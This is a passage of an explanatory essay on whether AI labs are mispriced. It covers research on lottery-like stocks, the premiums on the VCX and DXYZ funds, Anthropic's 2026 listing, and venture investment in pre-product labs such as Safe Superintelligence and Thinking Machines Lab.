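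Liu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Time-Varying Demand for Lottery*, also found that lottery-like shares rise before companies announce their earnings, apparently because gamblers like a bet that will soon pay out. Zhang, Kappou and Urquhart (2026), in *Conditional demand for lottery-type stocks*, found a similar pattern before major economic announcements between 1997 and 2023. In the five trading days before an announcement, the most lottery-like tenth of American shares beat the least lottery-like tenth by about 1%. That is as much as they lag in an average month in the older studies, and a short seller who starts in the wrong week has to bear the loss.

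Zhang and colleagues also give reason to doubt that only amateurs are interested in these shares. Around economic news, institutions' readership of Bloomberg stories about lottery-like companies was consistently high, while individuals' Google searches hardly changed. The institutions may not have bought the shares they read about, though.

### Small companies and short sellers

Most of the shares behind these results are in small companies and are hard to trade. Bali, Cakici and Whitelaw acknowledge this for their top group, though the low returns remain when they compare companies of similar size or liquidity. When they counted every company equally, which gives small companies more weight, the gap shrank from 1.03 to 0.65 points a month and became statistically borderline, so the very smallest companies do not produce the whole result. In *Prospect Theory and Stock Returns*, Barberis,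 Mukherjee and Wang (2014) scored shares by applying prospect theory to their past returns. They found that high scores predicted low returns, particularly among small companies, where they expected unsophisticated buyers to have more influence.

*Death or Jackpot* (Conrad, Kapadia and Xing, 2014) reports that institutions also own relatively little of the shares most likely to deliver an enormous gain. These shares are often issued by companies close to default. They earn little on average, and are probably harder to borrow and sell short because few institutions own them.

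Trading costs could take up much of the apparent profit from betting against such shares. Only 35% of the top group stays there from one month to the next, so a short seller following the rule would have to replace about 65% of the positions every month. If each replacement cost, say, 1%, trading would cost 0.65% a month before any borrowing fees, which is more than half the original gap. The shares could therefore stay overpriced for decades without anyone being able to make much from it, as at the racetrack. An investor who simply doesn't buy them pays none of these costs.

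### Is it really about skewness?

A share that jumps 24% in a day is almost certainly volatile, and researchers knew before *Maxing Out* that volatile shares earn low returns. Bali, Cakici and Whitelaw tried to separate the two effects and found that the low returns went with large one-day gains. Among shares with similar one-day gains, the more volatile ones earned more, as ordinary theory predicts for investors who don't diversify. Boyer and colleagues likewise found that forecast skewness helps explain why volatile shares do badly, and *Low Risk Anomalies* (2020) reaches a related conclusion about skewness that standard risk measures leave out. If investors are right to value that skewness, though, some of the apparent overpricing is a fair price for it.

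Low profits are another possible explanation for the poor returns on lottery-like stocks. *Real Options, Idiosyncratic Skewness, and Diversification* traces part of skewness to companies' options to expand, and finds this effect strongest in small, volatile companies that earn little on their assets. Unprofitable companies have tended to deliver poor returns anyway, so a measure of skewness may partly be measuring low profitability.

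The estimated overpricing depends heavily on how lottery-likeness is measured. Larry Swedroe, writing for the fund manager Alpha Architect, describes a 2020 study by Jiang, Wen, Zhou and Zhu that applied 16 measures of lottery-likeness to 1980–2018. Sorting shares by plain skewness gave a return gap of only 0.31 to 0.34 percentage points a month, compared with 1.08 to 1.36 when sorting by the largest one-day gain. Swedroe's own firm recommends funds that exclude lottery-like shares, so it has an interest in the conclusion that they are overpriced, but the difference between the two measures complicates that conclusion. *Stock Return Asymmetry* calls the evidence on skewness and returns "mixed and inconclusive", and notes that skewness was not statistically significant in Bali, Cakici and Whitelaw's own broader tests.

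One reply is that past skewness predicts future skewness poorly, which is why Boyer and colleagues built a better predictor. Another is that investors respond to the jump itself, which is easy to notice, and never calculate skewness. *Skewness* separates days with company news from days without and finds that skewness from the days without news has no significant relation to later returns. Some of the effect may therefore come from investors misreading news rather than from a preference for lottery-like assets. Also, with 16 measures to choose from, a few will look impressive by luck.

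### Has it lasted?

The one-day-gain result has held up across different periods. Bali, Cakici and Whitelaw got similar results with data starting in 1926, and the study Swedroe describes found a gap at least as large in data through 2018. Bali, Hirshleifer and colleagues cite research showing that lottery-like shares also underperform in other countries. *Skewness Managed Portfolios* reports about 8.8% a year from a strategy based on forecast skewness, roughly comparable to Boyer and colleagues' 1% a month.

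It is harder to say whether the effect has weakened since investors could read about it. *Maxing Out* appeared as a working paper in 2009 and in a journal in 2011. The main results of the later studies pool the years before and after publication, and the 1963–2022 average includes more than four decades from before the paper appeared. I would guess that publication did little to reduce overpricing in the shares that are hardest to short and more in the rest, but the pooled averages can't confirm this.

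The overpricing of small, speculative American shares is about as well documented as anything in the study of stock returns, but the reason for it is much less settled.

### What carries over to AI labs

Anthropic's shares resemble the shares in these studies in some ways. Few companies attract more attention, and its listing drew individual investors. Short sellers had few shares to borrow at first, because only about 8% of the fully diluted company had been sold. OpenAI and the pre-product labs have no publicly traded shares to borrow. The over-the-counter results seem most relevant to pre-product labs, which publish little financial information. But those labs raise money from professional investors who can ask questions and negotiate terms, whereas over-the-counter buyers were mostly individuals.

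The evidence comes mainly from companies small enough for a few enthusiasts to set the price, and Anthropic is far too large for that. The measures also capture a different kind of jackpot. One based on a stock's best daily return last month picks up the chance of another sudden jump, whereas the long shot in an AI lab is a payoff that may arrive in ten years or never. None of the measures was designed to detect such a payoff, which a share could offer while its daily price moved quite calmly.

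Averages over thousands of shares are also hard to apply to a single one. Anthropic closed its first day about 17% above the offer price, between Green and Hwang's averages for the least and most skewed listings, but a single company's return can fall in that range for many reasons.

The studies give a sense of how large the overpricing is. If a share lags by 1% a month for five months before its price corrects, it was about 5% too expensive at the start. The new listings suggest a larger error. If fairly priced shares held their value and the skewed ones lost 31% against them, first-day buyers paid about 45% too much. In the earlier worked example, with a $50 trillion payoff and no dilution, a price of $1.5 trillion implied a 5.4% chance of transformation. The right probability would be 5.0% if that price were 5% too high, and 2.4% if it were 45% too high. Even the larger error would be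 hard to distinguish from an ordinary disagreement about the discount rate, which can change the implied probability by about as much.

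## What have small investors paid for a share in AI labs?

Until Anthropic listed in November 2026, hardly any small investors could buy shares in a leading AI lab. OpenAI is still private, and private companies sell their stock mostly to professional investors and staff. Small investors could, however, buy listed funds that held some AI lab stock. For a short time in March 2026, they paid about $30 for each dollar of assets in one of these funds.

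Such funds give a more direct check on overpricing than lottery-like stocks do, because a fund states what its holdings are worth.

### How a fund's price can leave its assets behind

A fund's net asset value (NAV) is the stated value of its holdings per share, after subtracting debts. An ordinary mutual fund sells shares and buys them back at NAV, so the price can't differ from it. A closed-end fund doesn't buy its shares back on demand, so holders who want to leave have to sell on the stock exchange for whatever a buyer will pay.

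Shares in closed-end funds usually trade below net asset value (the value of the fund's holdings minus its debts), as the law firm Ropes & Gray notes. Fees are one reason, because a manager who charges 1.85% a year takes about 17% of a holding's value over ten years.

If a closed-end fund owned Apple and Microsoft shares, a large premium would not last. Traders would sell the fund short, buy Apple and Microsoft, and wait for the two prices to converge. If the fund owns shares in private labs, traders can't easily buy those shares, since many private companies restrict transfers of their stock. They may also be unable to borrow the fund's shares to sell short.

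When a fund's holdings are private, its manager estimates NAV at intervals, often from the latest funding round. An apparent premium may therefore partly reflect an out-of-date estimate.

### Thirty times NAV

The Fundrise Innovation Fund belongs to Fundrise, an investment platform best known for real estate. When Fundrise (2026) announced the listing, the fund had more than 100,000 investors and about $650 million. Anthropic made up 21% of the fund, the data software company Databricks 18%, OpenAI 10%, the defense company Anduril 7% and SpaceX 5%.

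The fund began trading on the New York Stock Exchange on 19 March 2026 under the ticker VCX. Its shares opened at around $42, reached $125 and closed at $76, according to Financial Samurai's *Stay Humble After a Large Investment Win*. The blog's author, a former equities professional who owned shares in the fund, had put the chance of a premium of 50% or more at only 30%. The premium at the close was about 300%.

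Shares in Fundrise's VCX fund peaked at $575 six days after listing. Ji (2026), in *The hot Fundrise VCX fund falls 45% as IPO mania subsides*, puts the net asset value (NAV) per share at $18.26, which makes the peak price over 31 times NAV. The newsletter writer Jorge (2026), in *Fundrise's own funds sold $45M of VCX. Retail unlocks Thursday*, gives a slightly higher audited NAV of $18.97, which makes it 30 times.

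The next day the short seller Citron Research announced a bet against the fund. The shares were down 45% partway through the session, the figure in Ji's headline, but recovered to close at $262, down 31%, according to Bloomberg's *Fund With Stakes in Anthropic, SpaceX Plunges After Short Report* (2026). Both percentages are measured from the previous close of about $380, so someone who had bought at $575 had lost 54% in a day.

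| Date in 2026 | VCX share price | Multiple of the audited $18.97 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 March, close | $76 | 4.0 |
| 25 March, peak | $575 | 30.3 |
| 26 March, close | $262 | 13.8 |
| 2 July, close | $77.56 | 4.1 |
| 12 August, close | $31.89 | 1.7 |
| 14 August, low | $28.71 | 1.5 |
| 17 August, close | $41.00 | 2.2 |

The July price comes from FinancialContent's *Fundrise Innovation Fund, LLC Common Shares of Limited Liability Company*, and the August prices come from Jorge's *We said a supply wall was coming* (2026).

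The August multiples are too high because the holdings had risen in value since the audit. Anthropic's valuation alone had risen from $350 billion to $965 billion. Financial Samurai's *VCX vs DXYZ*, written after that increase, estimates NAV at about $31, and the 12 August price was only 3% above that. The estimate may be too high, since its author had a large holding in VCX and Fundrise sponsors the blog. But an out-of-date NAV does little to explain the March peak, which was more than 18 times even this later estimate.

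### What would have justified $575?

If the same markup had applied to every holding, Anthropic would have been worth about 30 times $350 billion, or about $10.6 trillion, roughly double Apple's value in November. OpenAI, valued at $500 billion in October 2025, would have been worth about $15 trillion.

Suppose instead that the fund's other holdings were correctly valued and buyers were paying for Anthropic alone. Each VCX share contained about $3.98 of Anthropic and $14.99 of everything else. To reach $575, the Anthropic part had to be worth $560, or 141 times as much, so the whole company had to be worth

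141 × $350 billion ≈ $49 trillion

This is almost exactly the $50 trillion that Anthropic would be worth in the worked example if AI transformed the economy. That outcome was ten years away and had a 5% chance at the offering price. Even in that outcome, the best in the example, a buyer at $575 would only break even, before fees and any new shares Anthropic issued.

A deliberate taste for positive skewness can't easily explain buying VCX at $575, because that price left little room for gain. If Anthropic reached $49 trillion, a buyer at $19 would have made a 30-fold gain, but a buyer at $575 would have gained nothing. If OpenAI had also reached $50 trillion, the buyer at $575 would have gained only about a third.

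The premium is also far larger than theories of probability weighting predict. Even under Tversky and Kahneman's formula, a 1% chance of $100 is worth less than four times its expected value.

Many buyers probably planned to resell. Someone who bought at the first close for $76 and sold four trading days later for $380 got back five times what they paid. That payoff is also lottery-like, but it depended on finding another buyer within days and hardly at all on what AI would do in the next decade. Others may not have looked up the NAV. Fundrise did encourage buyers to think about transformative AI. Its *Q1 2026 letter* (2026) presents VCX as a way to share in AI's gains and raises the possibility of a "singularity driven explosion of living standards". But the blogger's "blue sky" forecast for VCX's NAV in 2028 was only $98, even assuming that Anthropic would list at about $2 trillion and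 keep rising.

### The holders who could not sell

Most of the fund's existing investors, who had the best reason to sell at $575, could not. Fundrise barred anyone who had bought before 20 February from selling for 180 days after the listing. Those who had bought later, in a short window before trading began, could sell at once. According to *VCX Tumbles Premarket* (Sri, 2026), Fundrise had also turned away hedge funds that wanted shares. Those funds might well have sold as the price rose.

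Judging by Jorge's trading figures, few of the fund's shares set its price. On the busiest day before August, about 1.4 million shares traded, or 4% of the fund. At $575 a share, the fund's 35.8 million shares had a market value of $20.6 billion, against assets of $679 million.

The lockup also made short selling harder. Restricted shares stayed with the fund's registrar, where brokers could not lend them out. Citron's report shows that some short selling was still possible. The share price fell by a third on the day of the report but remained almost 14 times NAV.

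According to Webull, Citron predicted that 100,000 investors would all be "looking at the same exit at the same time" when the lockup ended. Fundrise then moved the end of the lockup forward by a month, to 13 August (Fundrise, 2026). About 17% of the fund changed hands over the next two trading days, and the price rose, closing on 17 August 29% higher than on 12 August. Jorge, who had expected the extra supply to reduce the premium, admitted being wrong and declined to guess why.

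One possible reason is that the price had already fallen. VCX lost 59% between 2 July and 12 August, as traders who expected a wave of selling had good reason to sell first. Some of the selling came from a Fundrise affiliate, which sold about 560,000 shares for $45.2 million between 2 June and 31 July, at an average of $80.73, while ordinary holders waited. Jorge stresses that the sales were legal and that Fundrise disclosed them properly.

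Option prices also suggest that traders were preparing for the end of the lockup. AlphaQuery's *Fundrise Innovation Fund, LLC (VCX)* gives an implied annual volatility on 7 August of 224% for ten-day put options, which pay off if the price falls, and 146% for ninety-day puts. The ten-day figure corresponds to typical daily moves of about 14%, and because it is the higher of the two, traders expected the largest price moves to come soon. Some of the 224% may reflect difficulty borrowing shares, which makes puts more expensive because they are another way to bet on a fall.

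The lockup explains how a few enthusiasts could set the price, but not why they wanted the shares so badly. Scarce access to private companies is part of the reason, but Robinhood Venture Fund I, which also offered that access and listed the same month, traded poorly in its first week. VCX's buyers may have been attracted by its stakes in both leading labs or by its early momentum.

### The same companies at a discount

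Destiny Tech100 (DXYZ), a similar fund, listed in March 2024. Its shares traded as high as $105, more than 20 times their net asset value of less than $5.

The fund's NAV per share then rose from $6.44 at the end of 2024 to $19.97 a year later, according to Destiny Tech100 (2026), and to $24.56 by 31 March 2026. In late November 2026 the shares cost about $24. Someone who had bought at $105 was right about the companies, whose success helped NAV grow about fivefold, but had still lost 77%.

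The fund helped reduce its own premium by selling new shares at the market price, which raised about $244 million in one quarter at an average of $28.76 a share, according to Financial Samurai. When a fund sells shares above NAV, part of each new buyer's money adds to the value of existing holders' shares. If these sales took place in early 2026, as the size of the fund's cash holdings suggests, they account for roughly half of the rise in NAV per share from $19.97 to $24.56. They also left 31% of the portfolio in a money market fund holding Treasury bills, on which new shareholders still paid the 2.5% annual fee.

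By 19 November the premium had supposedly become a large discount. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Destiny Tech100 (DXYZ) trading at a 35% discount to NAV* (2026) repeats the 35% figure from a trader's post on X, which gave a share price of $24.26. At that price, a 35% discount implies a net asset value (NAV) of about $37 per share. The discount was only 1% relative to the NAV of $24.56 that the fund reported for the end of March.

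The higher NAV is plausible, though. At the end of March, each DXYZ share included about $4.45 of Anthropic. If the fund was then valuing Anthropic at $350 billion, as VCX had, repricing that stake would raise NAV to about $32 at a $965 billion valuation and about $39 at the IPO valuation of $1.5 trillion. The discount to NAV would then be between 25% and 38%. These estimates ignore dilution at Anthropic, any new DXYZ shares and changes in the fund's other holdings.

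The trader also put the fund's cash at 40% of its value. If both numbers were right, a buyer paid 65 cents for 40 cents of cash and 60 cents of company stakes, so the stakes came at a 58% discount. A discount that large is a reason to doubt the valuations. Some of the fund's exposure may also be less secure than owning shares, because DXYZ was also set up to make forward contracts, in which employees of private companies promise to hand over stock after a listing.

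The hedge fund Saba Capital bought $5.1 million of DXYZ at $24.25 a share on 24 November, according to Insidervault's *DXYZ insider trading*. InsiderPrint's *Destiny Tech100 (DXYZ) Stock Insider Trading* lists another $3.9 million in a filing three days later. DXYZ's chief executive, by contrast, had sold $14.0 million of shares and bought $1.8 million since July 2025.

Investors paid 20 times NAV for this fund in 2024 and possibly two-thirds of NAV in 2026. A fixed taste for long shots doesn't explain the drop, because the fund still held stakes in fast-growing private companies, and by 2026 a larger part of it was in the leading labs. Investors' enthusiasm, the supply of shares and the number of other ways to invest had all changed.

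### Tokens and perpetual futures

The cryptocurrency platforms Ventuals and PreStocks also let traders bet on Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX at any hour and with borrowed money, according to Bloomberg's *AI's Hottest Private Firms Have Booming Crypto Shadow Market* (May 2026).

A token tied to a private company is usually a claim on the token's issuer, which may own shares in the company or a stake in another vehicle that does. The token holder is not a shareholder of the company and depends on the issuer to keep its promise. VCX, a fund that held shares in a lab, also became available in March through a token representing the fund, which people could pledge as security for loans.

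A perpetual future is a bet on a price, with no end date and no ownership of shares. When the contract trades above a reference price, people betting on a rise make regular payments to people betting on a fall, which pulls the two prices together. For a listed company, the reference is the price on the stock exchange. An unlisted lab has no such price, so the platform has to construct one from funding rounds, private sales or recent trading in the contract itself. If it uses the contract's own trading, enthusiastic buyers can raise the reference along with the contract's price, so that the payments no longer hold the price down.

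Borrowing makes these bets more like lottery tickets. A trader who puts up $100 to control $500 of exposure doubles the money if the price rises by 20% and loses it all if the price falls by 20%. The platform can close the position as soon as the $100 is gone, so a trader who is right about a lab's future may still earn nothing if the price falls first.

Perpetual futures make it easier to bet on a fall, because traders don't have to borrow shares. If a contract on a lab stayed far above the price in private sales, the difficulty of borrowing shares would be a weaker explanation for the gap than it was for VCX.

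### Once anyone could buy Anthropic

SpaceX's listing on 12 June 2026, at $135 a share, was a first test of how much of the two funds' premium came from scarce access. Anyone could now own SpaceX without paying a fund manager. But SpaceX was only about 5% of VCX, which still traded at four times its audited NAV three weeks later. DXYZ had about 14% in SpaceX, so the listing took away more of the reason to own it.

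Anthropic's listing was a stronger test, because Anthropic was VCX's largest holding. On 19 November, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, VCX was down 8.6% and DXYZ 4.8%, according to EconoTimes' *Fundrise Innovation Fund Falls 8.6% Before Anthropic Trading* (2026). Anthropic had just sold shares at $83, above its planned range, which was good for the value of both funds' holdings. The funds fell anyway, which suggests that some of their owners had been paying for access.

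Investors who received shares in the offering paid $83, while those who bought when trading opened paid $111.50. The price closed that day at about $97 and had fallen below $83 by Thanksgiving, leaving those who bought at the open with a loss of roughly 26%. It then rose more than 40% from its low to a new high of $123.20 (Terrats, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, 2026). Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, that high implies a 10% chance of transformation, twice the chance implied by the offer price.

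News about the distant future can't easily explain swings like these, but lottery demand isn't the only other possible explanation. Few of Anthropic's shares were on the market, so a modest change in demand could move the price a long way, as it had with VCX. If lottery demand were the cause, individuals would also be net buyers on days when the price jumped, call options that pay only after an enormous rise would cost more than they returned on average, and money would flow into leveraged funds, which multiply a share's daily moves.

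Terrats, whose company builds products on Anthropic's models, thinks two weeks is too short to judge the stock. Other giant listings have often done poorly, though, with 11 of the 15 largest American IPOs since 2006 below their offer price after a year. That is a small group of very different companies, and a bad first year doesn't show that the buyers wanted a small chance of a huge gain.

Anthropic's new price of $123.20 a share valued the company at about $2.2 trillion, more than six times the $350 billion valuation used in VCX's NAV at its listing. Repricing only the fund's Anthropic stake, and ignoring dilution at Anthropic, makes a VCX share worth about $40, compared with the $575 that buyers paid at the peak.

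## Why do venture investors fund AI labs that have no product?

The small investors who overpaid for VCX were buying into companies with billions of dollars in revenue. Venture capital firms, which invest other people's money in young private companies, have backed dozens of labs with nothing to sell, which the press calls "neolabs". Well-known researchers usually lead these labs and put off developing products until the research has worked.

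Totals vary because people disagree about which companies belong in the group. Deedy Das of the venture firm Menlo Ventures counted more than 63 in May 2026, with about $48 billion raised and a combined valuation above $300 billion, according to 虎嗅网's *没有产品、没有营收，这家AI公司如何做到51亿美元估值？* (2026), a Chinese translation of a Forbes article. Leonis Capital, another venture firm, counted 119 labs, most without revenue, and $94.3 billion raised since 2024, according to its report in 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). Phillips's *Howard Marks* reports that Marks, a co-founder of the investment firm Oaktree, compares private AI startups to lottery tickets.

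### Five labs and their latest prices

Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's lab, aims to build AI that is safe and far more capable than people. It raised its first $1 billion in September 2024 at a $5 billion valuation, and its valuation reached $32 billion the next year. By July 2026 it had raised $7 billion, according to PitchBook figures in 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). LinkedIn listed 33 people as working there, or almost $1 billion of valuation per person.

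Nvidia then invested a reported $5 billion in SSI. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) notes that neither company disclosed the amount and that the lab still had no revenue. SSI plans to increase its computing power tenfold within a year. In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first product might be close.

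Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation before it had released anything. It now runs a platform for customizing models, and it released its first model in July 2026. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) gives the company's mission as building AI that "extends human will and judgment". In September the company was discussing a round of $5 billion to $6 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the new money, with Nvidia supplying about half, according to *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026). In November it was still preparing the round, and a third of the team had left, according to *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026).

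David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind, started Ineffable Intelligence to build digital environments in which AI can learn without human data. He has no plans for a product soon. One investor who heard the pitch complained that it came with no slides or memo and raised more questions than it answered. The company still raised $1.1 billion in 2026 at a headline valuation of $5.1 billion.

Flapping Airplanes has the more practical aim of training AI with less data and computing power and eventually selling the technology. It raised $1 billion in October at a $6 billion valuation, four times its value in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). One of its founders considers even a 10% gain in performance per chip very valuable, so its investors could do well even if AI doesn't transform the economy.

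Former Google chief scientist Jeff Dean founded Discovery Loop, the newest of the five, to speed up scientific research. AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, citing the Financial Times, reported in early December that the company had 43 staff and had raised $1.2 billion. In September, the company was planning a valuation of about $10 billion.

With no sales to examine, investors look mainly at who is involved. Kotite and Rosenberg write in *The Rise of NeoLabs* that what mattered at Safe Superintelligence was its team and its goal, rather than anything it had demonstrated. They are partners at Radical Ventures, which led Discovery Loop's round, so they have a financial stake in this way of choosing.

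Leonis compares the labs to biotechnology companies, which also spend years on research before they earn anything. A new drug has to pass clinical trials, and each result gives investors a reason to raise or lower the price. AI labs have no such trials, so investors can treat the popularity of one funding round as a reason to pay a higher price in the next. But Leonis points out that a breakthrough in AI can bring paying customers within months, whereas other research-heavy companies may need a decade.

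### Why a fund can afford nineteen failures

Venture firms expect most of their investments to fail. Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of 20 labs. One returns 50 times its money and the others return nothing:

1 × 50 × $5 million = $250 million

The fund has turned $100 million into $250 million over ten years, a return of 9.6% a year before fees, even though 19 of its 20 investments became worthless. Investing in companies that will probably fail can therefore be sound. A firm can also decline to invest more in a lab whose research disappoints, which is one of the real options described earlier.

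The result depends heavily on the odds. If each lab's chance of success is 2.5% instead of 5%, the average fund returns 1.25 times its money, or 2.3% a year. The stakes are worth half as much, but a buyer with Tversky and Kahneman's typical probability weighting would give success only about 30% less weight.

Investors are slow to learn from experience that they have made such a mistake. If the labs succeed or fail independently, a fund with the better odds still has a 36% chance of backing no winner, compared with 60% for a fund with the worse odds. A single fund without a winner is therefore weak evidence that its managers misjudged the odds.

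AI labs are also unlikely to succeed or fail independently. A shortage of chips or a collapse in the price of AI services could damage all 20 at once. Few funds can spread their money across 20 labs that each want $1 billion. The law firm Cravath (2026) reports that 0.05% of venture deals in 2025 received half of the money invested.

The entry price also limits the possible multiple. The table shows how much each lab would have to be worth for someone who invests at its latest known or proposed valuation to make 50 times their money.

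| Lab | Valuation | Value needed for a 50-fold return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $5.1 billion | $255 billion |
| Flapping Airplanes | $6 billion | $300 billion |
| Discovery Loop | about $10 billion (planned) | $500 billion |
| Safe Superintelligence | $32 billion (2025) | $1.6 trillion |
| Thinking Machines Lab | about $45 billion with the new money (proposed) | $2.25 trillion |

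If later share sales halve the buyer's stake, each figure in the last column doubles. For a 50-fold return, Safe Superintelligence would then have to be worth more than twice as much as Anthropic was at its IPO.

A lower target makes the group's combined valuation look less extravagant. At the 12% discount rate from the earlier example, labs worth $300 billion today have to be worth about $930 billion in ten years, or $1.3 trillion if new shareholders own 30% of them by then. One lab that matched Anthropic's $1.5 trillion would be enough, even if all the others were worthless. But if there is only a 50% chance of such a success, and the other labs return nothing, today's prices are almost 80% too high.

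### What venture investments have earned

The average return on venture investments is hard to measure because a startup usually gets a new price only when it raises money, goes public or is acquired, and many startups fail without getting one. Cochrane (2005), in *The Risk and Return of Venture Capital*, estimated the missing results for American funding rounds from 1987 to mid-2000. The recorded returns averaged 698%, over holding periods of different lengths. Including the estimates for the missing results, the average return was 59% a year.

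The typical investment grew about 15% a year, much less than the average. Returns had a standard deviation of 89 percentage points a year, and by Cochrane's method that spread accounts for roughly 40 points of the average. Much of the reward therefore came from a few very large gains. After adjusting for stock market movements, the average was still 32 points a year higher than the risk seemed to require.

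That would be a generous reward, but the data end near the peak of the dot-com boom. Cochrane also found similarly high average returns among the smallest Nasdaq shares in those years, so venture capital may have had no special advantage. The figures are also for returns on investments in companies, before the funds deducted their fees.

Harris, Jenkinson and Kaplan (2014) found in *Private Equity Performance* that, after fees, the average American venture fund started in the 1990s beat the stock market. The average fund started in the 2000s returned less than the market, even though its investors took more risk and tied up their money for longer than they would have in stocks.

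It will be years before we know how well the funds now investing in AI labs have done. *The cracks in venture are beginning to show* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports PitchBook data showing that, apart from a few giant listings, sales and IPOs of startups have stayed low every year since the pandemic. The software company Airtable sold for $1.28 billion in cash, 89% below its 2021 peak valuation of $11.7 billion. PitchBook's Emily Zheng expects recent funds to perform worse than their current valuations suggest. Anthropic's listing has produced large gains for its early backers, but funds without a stake in the company get none of them.

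### Why the headline valuation is too high

If investors pay $100 million for 10% of a lab, the headline valuation is $1 billion. That figure values every share at the price of the new investors' preferred shares. But preferred shareholders are normally entitled to their money back before common shareholders receive anything. If the lab does well, the new investors can convert to common shares and take their 10%.

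Suppose the lab has an even chance of selling for $1.5 billion or for $50 million, and ignore the time value of money.

| | Good sale | Bad sale | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole company | $1,500 million | $50 million | $775 million |
| New investors, with 10% | $150 million | $50 million | $100 million |
| Everyone else, with 90% | $1,350 million | $0 | $675 million |

The new investors paid a fair price, since their shares are worth $100 million on average. But the company is worth $775 million, so the headline valuation of $1 billion is 29% too high. That figure includes $900 million for everyone else's shares, which is 33% too much.

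Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, applied this reasoning to 135 American private companies with headline valuations above $1 billion. Using the share terms in each company's legal filings, they found that headline valuations averaged 48% above fair value. Kurz and colleagues cite this figure, which refers to the whole company. Common shares alone were overvalued by 56%. Gornall and Strebulaev estimated that 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion.

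The same percentage would reduce Safe Superintelligence's $32 billion valuation to about $22 billion. The actual adjustment could be quite different, because the lab has not published its share terms. The right to be paid first is also worth little if a failed lab has already spent all its money on computing. In the example, if a bad sale brought in nothing and the new investors still paid a fair price, the headline valuation would be accurate.

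Ineffable Intelligence's $5.1 billion valuation is inflated for another reason, which is that it leaves out an earlier purchase at a much lower price. Sequoia and others first invested $11 million at a valuation of $55 million. About a month later, investors including Sequoia put in $1.1 billion at a valuation of $4 billion before the new money. If the $4 billion included the shares from the first purchase, the price per share had risen about 60-fold, and the $11 million stake was worth some $670 million on paper. The average price across both purchases valued the company at about $3.2 billion.

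Founders have reason to publicize the higher figure because it attracts customers, more investors and, above all, staff. Researchers who join after the announcement may receive options priced near that figure, so they bear more of the risk for less of the gain. Brendan Foody, who runs the AI company Mercor, called the practice a "Sequoia scam" and added that other top firms do it too. Sequoia partner Shaun Maguire called the label unfair, saying other investors had chosen to pay several times more than Sequoia would.

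### Incentives that favor long shots

Fund managers can prefer long shots even if they judge every probability correctly. They commonly receive an annual fee and about 20% of the fund's profits, but don't pay 20% of its losses. Suppose a $100 million fund can follow one of two strategies. The cautious strategy produces $150 million for certain. The long-shot strategy has a 10% chance of producing $1.2 billion and otherwise loses everything, so it averages $120 million.

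| | Cautious | Long shot, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Managers' share of profits | $10 million | $22 million |
| Left for the fund's investors | $140 million | $98 million |

The managers earn more than twice as much from the strategy that loses their investors money.

Investors also fund these labs because they fear missing the one big winner. If one company produces most of a fund's return, failing to own it costs more than backing several companies that fail. Some funds that missed OpenAI and Anthropic see the new labs as a second chance, according to 虎嗅网. Others may be able to profit even if a lab never succeeds, by selling their shares at a higher price while demand stays strong, as some buyers of VCX probably hoped to do.

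Chip suppliers have different reasons from venture investors for funding AI labs. According to 虎嗅网's *离开大厂的第一百天，他们成了独角兽* (2026), at least nine AI companies passed a $1 billion valuation within six months of their founding in 2026. Nvidia had invested in four of them and its rival AMD in three, and only one of the nine was profitable.

Suppose a chipmaker invests $5 billion in a lab, which spends it all on chips that cost the chipmaker $1.5 billion to make. The chipmaker makes a $3.5 billion profit on the sale, so it gains overall if its stake is worth more than $1.5 billion. It can therefore afford to pay over three times what the stake is worth to an ordinary investor. This is true only if nobody else would have bought the chips. When chips are scarce, the chipmaker gives up other sales to serve the lab, so the stake costs it about $5 billion.

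*英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) points out that Nvidia's investment in Safe Superintelligence also won it a customer from Google, whose chips the lab had mainly used. Nvidia had seen some of the lab's confidential research before it invested, so its decision is better evidence of the lab's quality than an outsider's enthusiasm would be. But the price it paid may still reflect its interest in selling chips.

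### How far reputation restrains the funds

Pension funds, university endowments and other large institutions supply much of the money that venture firms invest, and they can refuse to back a firm's next fund if the last one did badly. Chung, Sensoy, Stern and Weisbach (2012), in *Pay for Performance from Future Fund Flows*, studied private equity funds, a category that includes venture capital. They estimated that for a typical first-time fund, the effect of good results on future fundraising was worth about as much to the managers as their share of the current fund's profits.

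In the invented fund, the long-shot strategy gives the managers an extra $12 million on average but has a 90% chance of wiping out the fund. If that loss cost them more than about $13 million in future income, they would do better to be cautious. Fund contracts often give managers further reason for caution by requiring them to invest some of their own money and to repay profit shares that later losses cancel out.

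Reputation can also encourage managers to take long shots. A manager who turned $100 million into $1.2 billion could easily raise a larger fund, and institutions may remember that success longer than they would an ordinary failure.

The restraint also works slowly. A fund typically lasts ten years or more, and its managers usually raise the next one well before they have sold most of their holdings. Institutions then have to judge the managers partly on headline valuations, which a new funding round can raise immediately. According to Dina, the report of Thinking Machines Lab's $40 billion valuation came from what the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz had told its own investors while the round was still under discussion.

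Some of the labs' backers don't depend on these institutions. Nvidia invests its own money and answers to shareholders who care mostly about chip sales. Ineffable Intelligence also received money from Britain's sovereign AI fund and the British Business Bank, which both invest on behalf of taxpayers.

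## Are AI labs overpriced, underpriced or fairly priced?

Venture funds and chip suppliers have reasons to pay a lot for a lab, and these reasons have little to do with its expected value. They make overpricing more plausible, but demonstrating it requires an estimate of what the lab is worth. In the earlier worked example, with a $50 trillion payoff and no dilution, a price of $1.5 trillion is 43% too high if the chance of that payoff is 2.5%, about right at 5%, and a third too low at 10%.

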